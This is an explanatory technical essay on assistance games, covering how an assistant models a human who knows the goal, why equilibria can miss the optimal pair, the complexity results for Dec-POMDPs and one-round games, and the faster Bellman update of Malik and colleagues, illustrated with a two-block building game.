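# Modelling the human in assistance games: the cost of equilibrium and iterated best response, and the alternatives

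## Assistance games and why they need a model of the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task when only the person knows the goal. Both receive the same reward, which depends on that goal, so the machine has to infer the goal from what the person does. The machine might be a robot arm or software. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email client that has to infer from its user's actions whether they put urgent work mail or social messages first, and then decide which replies to suggest and how to sort the inbox.

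Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goal by assuming that they act efficiently to reach it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using these methods directly to build an assistant. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the person's reward the robot's reward, so that the robot wants the person to have coffee. The second flaw is harder to fix. A person who knows that a robot is watching may act inefficiently on purpose to teach it, for example by explaining a step or showing where the backup coffee is. A method that assumes every action is an efficient step towards the goal cannot account for this teaching. They therefore modelled the problem as a game in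 which the person is a second player, with their own reasons to inform the robot.

More recently, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant way of training chat assistants. In that method, people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, which can reward an answer that only looks helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so an assistant that is unsure of the goal can have good reason to ask. But the assistant then needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, and the right model is hard to determine even in very small games.

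### The players, what they see and what they earn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a tuple, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. Its parts are:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the superscript R stands for "robot");
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the next state is s′ after the two actions in state s;
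- Θ, the set of possible goals, with θ for a single goal;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution from which the first state and the goal come;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The human sees θ at the start, and the assistant never does. The players share all other information: both know the prior, and both see the current state and each other's past actions. In the original definition, they act simultaneously. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) let the human move first in each time step, so the assistant sees the human's move before it replies.

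A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy πᴿ can depend only on what the assistant has seen. A pair of policies has one score, the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The score is an average over the goals in the prior and any randomness during play. It includes no separate reward for the human's teaching or the assistant's learning, but either can still be worthwhile because a well-informed assistant can get more reward for both players.

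### A game with two blocks left

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work through a small building task that is useful for seeing all this in numbers. A human and an assistant are putting up a shape out of blocks, and two blocks remain. The human places one and then the assistant places the other, each either at the side of the structure or on top of it. Goal A needs both blocks at the side. Goal B needs one of each. A correct placement earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, which gives these totals:

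| Human's block, assistant's block | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose that the prior puts probability 0.2 on goal A and 0.8 on goal B.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) represents the human's policy in a one-round game as a map from goals to actions, and the assistant's policy as a map from the human's actions to replies. The building game has two goals and two actions for each player, so each player has four possible policies and there are 16 pairs. The optimal pair is the one with the highest J. In this game, the human places the block at the side for goal A and on top for goal B, and the assistant always places its own block at the side. The team earns 2 for either goal.

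A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed policy of the other player. For the assistant,

br(πᴴ) = the πᴿ that maximises J(πᴴ, πᴿ),

and the human's best response to a given πᴿ has the same form. In an equilibrium each policy is a best response to the other. With a shared reward the optimal pair is always an equilibrium, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out: a player who could gain by switching alone would raise the score of the whole team, and then the pair would not have been optimal.

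The reverse does not hold. Suppose the human places the block at the side whatever the goal, and the assistant answers "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". The team earns 0 under goal A and 2 under goal B, or 1.6 on average. The human cannot gain by changing, since a block on top would also earn 0 under A and 2 under B against this assistant. The assistant cannot gain either. It learns nothing about the goal from a block at the side, so answering with "side" would earn 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, against 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for "top". Neither can improve on 1.6 by changing alone, although the best pair of strategies earns 2.

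Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the optimal pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees the goal. An assistant that meets a new user has had no chance to coordinate with them beforehand.

### The circle

The assistant's belief b is its probability distribution over goals. When the human takes action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one, b⁺:

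b⁺(θ) = b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b; θ) / Σ b(θ′) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b; θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all goals θ′. The likelihood, which measures how strongly the action supports each goal, is the human's own policy. So the assistant needs to know both the action the human took and what the human would have done with every other goal.

In the building game the reply to a block on top is easy, because a block at the side is the better answer under both goals. Only the reply to "side" is open. If the assistant's new belief in goal A is b⁺, answering with "side" earns 2b⁺ on average and answering with "top" earns 2(1 − b⁺), so "side" is right when b⁺ is above one half. Now assume that a human with goal A always starts with "side", and write q for the probability that a human with goal B does so too. Bayes' rule gives

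b⁺(A) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q),

which is above one half only if q is below one quarter. The assistant's reply to a person who wants A thus hangs on how often somebody who wanted B would have made the same move.

But the human chooses q, and a sensible choice depends on how the assistant will respond. If the assistant answers "side" with "side", a human with goal B earns 0 by starting at the side and 2 by starting on top, so q should be 0. "Side" is then a sure sign of A, which justifies the assistant's reply. If the assistant answers "side" with "top", a human with goal B earns 2 either way. Then q can equally be one half or 1, and "side" remains weak evidence for A, which also justifies the assistant's reply. Both readings of the same block are therefore self-confirming, and neither Bayes' rule nor reward maximisation is enough to choose between them.

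An assistant that assumes people ignore it can give them a reason to stop ignoring it, so this assumption doesn't always avoid the difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with an example. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. A human who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this will make 90 staples if it sees the human make two staples, and 50 of each item if it sees one of each.

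For a human with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and a paperclip plus a staple is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the assistant would make two staples. The assistant would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human had instead made one of each, the assistant would have made 100 items worth 50. The human would give up 0.02 and gain 4.1. For every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), the human does better by breaking the rule the assistant relies on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this as br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the policy of an expert who ignores the assistant and br is the best response. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even at some loss of immediate reward.

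*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes this circularity as an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The assistant needs a belief about the human's goal. To predict the assistant, the human needs a belief about that belief, the assistant then needs a belief about the human's belief, and so on. The paper adds that rationality and prior coordination, which game theorists often take for granted, are substantial assumptions when one of the players is a person.

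### Fixing the human's policy

Fixing one of the two policies removes the circular dependence between them, and designers of assistants usually fix the human's. This leaves a planning problem for a single agent. The basic form is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state whose probability depends only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), some of the state is hidden, so the agent has to plan with a belief about it, which it updates from its observations.

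An assistance game with a fixed human fits this form exactly. The hidden part of the state is the human's goal θ, and the observation is the human's action, which has probability πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ). Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the general result that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is the same problem as solving a POMDP. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already fixed the human in its "hidden-goal MDP", which takes the user's policy as given and does not require it to be optimal in any sense.

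Gori and colleagues note that a single-agent model of this kind assumes a known and stationary user, so it cannot represent one who adapts strategically to the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about the goal, and the human's depend on these and the goal itself. Laidlaw and colleagues drop the belief for simplicity, so their modelled human acts only on the state and the goal. This human can still give informative signals, but cannot adjust them to what the assistant has already learned.

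The assistant's move now depends on which human policy the designer puts in its model. In the building game, two assistants with the same prior can see the same "side" block and respond differently. The one whose model has q = 0 answers with "side", and the one whose model has q = 1 answers with "top". If the person wants A, the first assistant finishes the shape and the second spoils it.

Most hand-written models of the human use a Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out the worse ones:

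πᴴ(a | s; θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available to the human. Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a when the goal is θ, and β sets how reliably the human picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. With two actions worth 2 and 0, the better one has probability 0.88 at β = 1 and above 0.99 at β = 3. As β goes to infinity, the policy puts all its probability on the best action, split evenly if several tie. The noise is useful because, if the model gave every mistake zero probability, a single mistake by the human would make the assistant permanently rule out the true goal.

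The formula does not specify what Q measures. Q could be the value of an action to a human who works alone or to one who predicts how the assistant will react, or it could come from a plan for both players together. The choice of Q matters at least as much as that of β, because if Q is calculated for a human who ignores the assistant, no value of β will make the modelled human signal to it.

Even with the human fixed, exact planning in a POMDP is hard, because the assistant has to weigh everything that it might learn later. A common shortcut, QMDP, plans as if all uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the next action. For each possible goal it computes Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), now the value of the two actions when both players know θ from then on, and picks the reply with the highest average under the current belief:

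aᴿ = the action that maximises Σ b⁺(θ) Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The shortcut assigns no value to an action that only gathers information, such as a clarifying question. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the assumption optimistic in general, but it does not worsen the assistant's performance in the building game, because the assistant places the last block.

### Four ways to choose the human

One can solve the game for an optimal pair of policies and use the human's policy as the model. The two policies then fit each other by construction, and in the building game the team earns 2. But this works only if the person follows that policy, and there may be several optimal pairs.

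Another option is iterated best response, which starts from a simple model of the human, computes the assistant's best response to it, then computes the human's best response to that assistant, and keeps alternating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention it as one of the approximations that their results can justify.

A designer can also decide in advance how many levels deep the reasoning goes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop at an assistant that expects the human to anticipate a naive assistant. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) avoid the nesting by modelling the human as someone who works out a single joint plan for both partners and expects the assistant to do its share. They suspect that equilibria require people to be more game-theoretically optimal than they are.

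The last option is to learn the human's policy from data. Laidlaw and colleagues do this in a Minecraft building game, with human models based on imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. They argue that earlier models, which came from planning or reinforcement learning, can differ a good deal from real behaviour, and that an assistant that misreads how people communicate may serve them badly.

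## The cost of computing an optimal pair of policies

The usual objection to taking the model of the human from an optimal pair of policies is that computing the pair is intractable. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the word in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a cooking game with two recipes and three ingredients. To a complexity theorist, it means that no algorithm is fast on every game of some type. It can also mean that one particular method needs exponentially more work as the number of goals grows, though another might do better, or that the program takes longer than a person will wait. Worst-case hardness is no obstacle if the game is small, and a slow computation does little harm if it finishes before the assistant meets its user.

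### All 16 pairs in the building game

The building game is small enough to solve by brute force. The table gives the average score of every pair of policies, with weight 0.2 on goal A and 0.8 on goal B.

| Human's policy | Assistant: always side | Assistant: same as human | Assistant: opposite of human | Assistant: always top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side for A, side for B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
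| side for A, top for B | **2.0** | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| top for A, side for B | 0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| top for A, top for B | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Only one pair earns the maximum of 2.0, and six earn 1.6. A pair is an equilibrium if its score is the highest, or tied for the highest, in both its row and its column. The optimal pair and four of the six that earn 1.6 are equilibria, so an algorithm that stops at the first equilibrium it finds can easily miss the optimal pair.

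There are two ways to avoid treating all 16 pairs as separate candidates. One is to go row by row and find the assistant's best response to each human policy, which yields 1.6, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.6. The other is to go column by column and find the human's best response to each assistant policy, which yields 2.0, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6. Both searches find the optimal pair. In larger games, however, the table can have far more rows than columns, or the reverse, and then the choice of search matters a great deal.

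### Planning for two players with private histories

A policy may have to specify an action for every history a player could have seen, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. An assistance game is a two-agent case of the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, a general model in which several agents share one reward but each makes its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with two agents and fewer steps than states.

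Complexity classes group yes-or-no problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Here the problem is to decide whether some pair of policies scores at least a given amount. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. EXP allows exponential time, and NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

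Mathematicians have proved that P differs from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs can exist, even if P turns out to equal NP. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues turn a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a square floor of a given size can be covered with given types of tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the game, each agent privately learns one location on the floor and must name the tile there. The agents lose reward if their two answers break the rules, for instance by naming mismatched tiles for neighbouring locations. Neither agent knows the other's location, so the only safe plan is for both to answer from one complete, legal tiling they agreed on in advance. Anyone who can find a perfect pair of policies for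 the game can therefore solve the puzzle. The puzzle is hard because a few binary digits can specify an enormous floor.

This construction needs two agents who each learn something that the other does not. Bernstein and colleagues proved the same hardness even for games in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state. Assistance games avoid the NEXP-completeness of the wider class of games because only the human sees everything, the assistant has no private information, and the human's one private fact never changes.

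### A coordinator who plans for both players

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to turn a problem with several decision-makers into a problem with one. The single decision-maker is an imagined coordinator who sees only what all the players know in common. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, which is a rule that maps the player's private information to an action, because the right action may depend on information the coordinator can't see.

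Their smallest example has two controllers, who each see a shared bit and a private bit and then pick one of two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 policies and there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has already seen the shared bit only has to choose a prescription for each controller, which assigns an action to each value of the private bit. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all.

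Nayyar and colleagues proved that every set of policies for the players corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the coordinator can do exactly as well as the players could without it. No one has to act as the coordinator during the game, because the players know everything the coordinator knows. Each player can do the same computation alone and follow their own prescription.

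Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to assistance games. The assistant has no private information, so its prescription is an action. The human's prescription is a decision rule that assigns an action to every goal. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state combines the world state and the goal, so it has |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy with the same value.

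In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's past observations. After ten steps with four possible observations at each, one player could have any of 1,048,576 observation histories. In an assistance game with 100 world states and 10 goals, the coordinator has 1,000 hidden states however long the game lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduction as exponential.

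In the building game, for example, the coordinator starts with a belief of 0.2 in goal A and picks one of four decision rules for the human. Under the rule "side for A, top for B", the first block reveals the goal, and a reply at the side earns 2 in either case. Under "side for both", the block reveals nothing, so the belief stays at 0.2 and the best reply is "top", which earns 1.6 on average. The rule "top for A, side for B" also reveals the goal, but if the goal is A, the first block is wrong and the team can get no more than 0, so the average is again 1.6. "Top for both" also averages 1.6. These are the four row results from the table.

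### How the coordinator's actions multiply

The number of hidden states grows only in proportion to the number of goals. The number of actions grows much faster. A decision rule picks one of |Aᴴ| human actions for each of |Θ| goals, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator can combine each rule with each of the assistant's actions, and this gives it

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| actions,

as Malik and colleagues point out. If both players have four actions, the count runs as follows.

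| Goals | Decision rules for the human | Coordinator's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

These are the options at a single step, and they multiply with each further step of planning. The standard exact method, value iteration, works backwards from the end of the game. It builds conditional plans, each with a first action and a follow-up plan for each possible next observation. With A actions and Z possible observations, there are A one-step plans and A · Aᶻ two-step plans before the method discards the useless ones.

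Malik and colleagues measured the effect in a version of the cooking game with two ingredients. At each step, each player can add either ingredient or do nothing, so each has three actions. With two recipes, the coordinator has 3² · 3 = 27 actions and 531,441 possible two-step plans. With three recipes, it has 81 actions and about 43 million two-step plans. Exact value iteration took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three. With four, it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. In a separate test with three ingredients, it found no solution within two hours.

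Six and a half minutes is far too long if the assistant has to plan while somebody waits in the kitchen. It is acceptable if a designer solves the game once in advance, because the assistant then only has to update its belief and look up its action. The failure at four recipes is more serious, since planning in advance on that machine would not help. But the method that failed lists every decision rule, and Malik and colleagues avoided this with a modified planning step that computes the human's best action directly from the assistant's plan.

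### The hardness that POMDPs have anyway

A better way of handling the actions still leaves a POMDP to solve. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning is P-complete if the agent sees the state and PSPACE-complete if part of the state is hidden. An agent that sees the state needs only one action for each state at each step, while an agent that doesn't may need a different action for each of exponentially many sequences of observations. They concluded that the hidden-state problem is even less likely to have a polynomial-time solution than the NP-complete problems.

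The PSPACE result applies to games with a fixed number of steps. For POMDPs without a fixed end, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given score, a result that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits to Madani and colleagues (1999). With discounting, however, a planner can ignore the distant future and still come arbitrarily close to the best score. Considering only policies with a short description reduces the hardness but doesn't remove it, since *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* puts that version of the problem in NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE and contains all of NP.

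Fixing the human's policy cuts the number of actions to |Aᴿ| but does not remove this hardness. These theorems are about POMDPs in general, including those whose hidden state changes. In an assistance game only the goal is hidden, and it never changes, so such games might have been an easy special case.

### Hardness in a single exchange

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues closed off much of that hope. They study a one-step assistance game that the same two players repeat for T rounds. The human moves first in each round, the goal may change from one round to the next, and the reward is between 0 and 1. They write N for the number of goals, M_H for the number of human actions and M_A for the number of assistant actions. The table of policies for a single round has M_H^N rows and M_A^(M_H) columns, which makes

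M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs.

With ten goals and four actions per player, there are about 268 million pairs of policies. Yet this game is easy to solve by columns, because there are only 4⁴ = 256 assistant policies, and finding the human's best response to each takes 40 look-ups, one for each combination of goal and action. The number of columns doesn't depend on the number of goals, but it grows very quickly with the number of human actions. With 20 actions per player, there are 20²⁰ assistant policies, or about 10²⁶. Both searches are impractical only if a game has both many goals and many human actions.

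Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that for games of that kind there is no efficient way to find the optimal pair unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the maximum coverage problem. Given a collection of sets and a number k, the task is to choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a goal, each set is a reply the assistant can give, and the human has k actions. A reply earns 1 if its set contains the goal and 0 otherwise. The human's action earns nothing and is only a signal. Since the assistant sees only k different signals, it can use at most k different replies, and the best pair of policies is the one whose k replies cover the most goals.

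Suppose there are six equally likely goals, two signals and three replies. The first reply suits goals 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second suits 1, 2 and 5, and the third suits 3, 4 and 6. The optimal pair of policies uses the second and third replies, which together serve all six goals. It leaves out the first reply, even though that reply suits the most goals, because a pair of policies that uses it can serve only five, whichever other reply it adds.

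With three replies, anyone can check the combinations by hand. For large collections, Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage. A simple greedy rule achieves this fraction by repeatedly adding the set that covers the most new elements. Each of its k steps closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage, so at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left at the end, and this approaches 1/e as k grows. Through the construction above, the same limit on efficient algorithms applies to assistance games, even if all rewards are 0 or 1.

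Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite Chu and Halpern (2001) for the earlier result that finding an optimal strategy in games with common payoffs is hard in general. The new proof shows that neither having one fully informed player nor accepting a pair of policies within, say, 10 per cent of the optimum removes the difficulty.

### Learning algorithms that reach the limit

They also give algorithms that reach 63 per cent. To measure them, they define the assistance regret, which compares what the players earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same goals:

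regret = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴿ; θₜ)

The maximum is over all pairs of policies, and πₜᴴ and πₜᴿ are the policies the players used in round t. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For any α above 1 − 1/e, no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can achieve this at a useful rate unless RP = NP. RP is the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with errors in one direction only, and few theorists expect it to equal NP. The argument is that such an algorithm could be used to solve hard coverage problems. One would run it on the corresponding game with random goals until its average regret was small, then check whether any of the policy pairs it had used scored well.

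For α equal to 1 − 1/e, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues begin with a central planner who chooses both policies before each round. The planner searches by columns. It represents an assistant policy as a set S that contains one pair (aᴴ, aᴿ) for each human action, and the value of that policy for a goal is the best reward in the set:

V_θ(S) = the maximum of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) over the pairs in S

In the building game, "always side" is the set {(side, side), (top, side)}. It contains a pair worth 2 for goal A and another worth 2 for goal B, so its average value is 2. This value function is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. A new pair adds no more value to a set than to any of its subsets. The planner uses this property by allowing fractional policies, such as half of one reply and half of another. It finds good fractional policies with standard convex optimisation methods, then rounds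 them at random to real ones. The rounding preserves at least 63 per cent of the value on average. The planner's regret is of order M_H √(T log M_A), and its running time is polynomial.

A person and an assistant have no central planner, so in the decentralised version the human runs the planner's algorithm on the goals seen so far and plays the human's half of the result. The assistant runs a separate learning routine for each human action and adjusts its replies according to the rewards. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus what the assistant loses in catching up each time the plan changes, plus a small term for the chance that the plan changes unusually often. Keeping regret low therefore requires a plan that rarely changes and an assistant that adapts fast. The resulting regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, so halving the average regret per round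 takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The rate improves to √T if the players can agree on a code beforehand, and no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Whenever the plan changes, the human signals this by playing a prearranged random string of actions, then encodes the assistant's new policy in further actions. If each player has four actions and there are 65,536 rounds, the signal takes 16 rounds and communicating the policy takes another four.

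These are long-run guarantees, and they may become useful only after a very large number of rounds. With four actions per player, the leading term of the T^(3/4) bound is 16/T^(1/4) per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. No round can lose more than 1, so this term is uninformative until it falls below 1, which happens only after 65,536 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so actual performance could be much better.

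The factor of 63 per cent is also a weak lower bound for an easy game. With the rewards of the building game rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the optimal pair earns 1, and 63 per cent of that corresponds to 0.53 on the original scale. An assistant that always does the opposite of what the human does earns 1.6 on the original scale without learning anything.

The scheme also requires conditions that many real assistants would not meet. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, whereas in the original assistance game it learns only from the states and the human's actions. The human has to run an optimisation algorithm, so the result shows what two cooperating programs can compute and is not a realistic model of a person. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each goal after watching the earlier rounds, the regret of any algorithm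 can grow in proportion to T. With three goals and two human actions, it is at least T/6, because in every round there is some goal that the players would get right at most half the time. Even without an adversary, the guarantee doesn't apply if a user's next request depends on what the assistant has just done.

### One goal over a long game

In the assistance game of the previous section, the human keeps the same goal and the players act many times. The hardness result still applies, because a game with one exchange is equivalent to a longer game in which every later reward is zero. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the optimal score in every assistance game with non-negative rewards.

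This limit doesn't mean that a typical long game is hard. The coverage construction depends on a shortage of signals. If signalling loses no reward and there are at least as many signals as goals, the human can give each goal its own signal and the difficulty disappears. A longer game may provide enough signals. Five steps with four actions each make 1,024 messages, which is enough to name any one of 1,000 goals, provided the task can be delayed for five steps.

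The algorithms, however, do not carry over. They need many rounds in which the assistant can try a reply, see what it earned and do better the next time the human takes the same action. In a long game the assistant may have only one chance at each stage of the task. If the human's whole sequence of actions were treated as a single action, a running time that is polynomial in the number of actions would become exponential in the length of the game. Ten steps with four possible actions each make 1,048,576 sequences. The assistant would also have to start acting before the sequence was complete. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed goal to future work.

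## The case for solving the game by using what the human knows

Planners in 2018 ran out of memory on a kitchen with four recipes mostly because they listed the human's decision rules, not for the reasons given in the hardness results. Listing the rules is unnecessary if the human knows the goal and can pick the best action for it.

### What a solution is good for

Every method that takes less computation can be judged against the optimal pair's score. If an assistant helps to cook the right dish 70 per cent of the time, a designer who doesn't know the optimal score can't tell whether the assistant misreads people or the task ends too soon for anyone to do better. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use another upper bound that is easier to compute, the value the team would reach if the assistant knew the goal from the start. Any gap between this value and the optimal score is due to the assistant's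 ignorance of the goal, and no model of the human can remove it. In the building game both are 2, so a well-coordinated team loses nothing because of that ignorance.

Solving the game also shows when and how the human should teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that research on optimal teaching makes the learner's progress the objective. In an assistance game, that progress matters only as far as it helps with the task, so the optimal human doesn't teach when teaching would lose more reward than it gains. The designer doesn't have to guess which actions will serve as signals. In one of the kitchens below, an optimal signal is to do nothing for a turn, which a designer writing the signals by hand could easily overlook.

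### Removing the decision rules from the search

A conditional plan for the assistant is a pair σ = (aᴿ, v), where aᴿ is the action to take now and v assigns a follow-up plan to each human action. By the time value iteration evaluates σ, it has already computed the value of every follow-up plan. The value of following σ from s is α(s; σ), where s now stands for a world state together with a goal.

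If the human's behaviour were a fixed part of the environment, the value of a plan would follow the usual recursion, called the Bellman update:

α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′, aᴴ | s, aᴿ) α(s′; v(aᴴ))

The sum runs over next states and human actions. In an assistance game the planner does not have P in advance, because the human's action depends on what the assistant will do next. The coordinator gets round this by trying every decision rule. Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner already has the missing information, since σ fixes the assistant's response to each human action and the planner has stored the value of each response. Their modified update has three steps:

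1. Take a plan σ and look up the follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each human action.
2. For each state and goal, compute what each action is worth to the human: Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α(s′; v(aᴴ)).
3. Keep only the highest of these values, since a rational human will choose that action.

The update becomes

α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α(s′; v(aᴴ)),

where the maximum is over the human's actions and the sum is over next states.

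Dropping every decision rule except the one that picks the best action for each goal does not lower the score. For a given plan and world state, the average value of a decision rule δ is Σ b(θ) Q_H(δ(θ); θ). Each term depends only on the action δ assigns to that goal, so choosing the best action for each goal separately produces the best rule. This requires the human to know both the goal and the state. If the human were unsure of either, a single action would have to serve several possible situations, and the terms could not be maximized separately.

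In the building game the assistant has four plans to compare, and the human's choice follows from each.

| Assistant's plan | Value for goal A | Value for goal B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always side | 2 (human plays side) | 2 (human plays top) | **2.0** |
| same as human | 2 (side) | 0 (either) | 0.4 |
| opposite of human | 0 (either) | 2 (either) | 1.6 |
| always top | 0 (side) | 2 (side) | 1.6 |

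This is the search by columns from the full table of 16 pairs. The modified update repeats this search at every step of a longer game.

The planner's action set shrinks from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|. With ten goals and four actions per player, it falls from 4,194,304 actions to 4. The planner must still evaluate each plan for every state, goal and human action, but this work grows only linearly with the number of goals.

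### A human who makes mistakes

The coordinator's decision rule tells the human what to do and assumes that they do it. The modified update can drop this assumption. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely each one is:

α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | Q_H) Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ)

The only requirement is that the human's action probabilities depend on the values Q_H, so a Boltzmann policy fits. A human who follows this policy makes mistakes but still anticipates the assistant, because Q_H includes the assistant's response.

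The human's mistakes can change which plan is best. With β = 1 in the building game, the human chooses an action worth 2 over one worth 0 with probability 0.88, so "always side" earns 1.76 on average. "Opposite of human" earns 1.6 however badly the human chooses. Once β falls below about 0.69, the human errs so often that "opposite of human" becomes the better plan.

The proof that the modified update finds the optimal policy covers only a rational human, and the result may not hold for a noisy one. Suppose again that the human's two actions are worth 2 and 0, for an average of 1.76 at β = 1. If the assistant responded to the worse action in a way that made it worth −2, the human would avoid it more reliably and the average would rise to 1.93. Value iteration normally discards a follow-up plan if another is better in every state, so it would discard the harsh response and could miss the plan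 with the highest average. This may not matter much, since few people would want an assistant that prevents mistakes by punishing them.

### What the update achieved in 2018

Malik and colleagues tested the method on kitchens in which the team earns a reward of 1 for the right dish and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients and three recipes, the modified update cut the time for exact value iteration from 395 seconds to 0.11, a factor of about 3,500. With six recipes, it took 0.31 seconds. The update is faster because it has fewer plans to evaluate. With three actions per player, there are 3 · 3³ = 81 two-step plans for any number of recipes, instead of the coordinator's millions.

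The game takes longer to solve with each extra ingredient, because both players gain another action. The new method took five seconds with three ingredients, a case where the old method had timed out.

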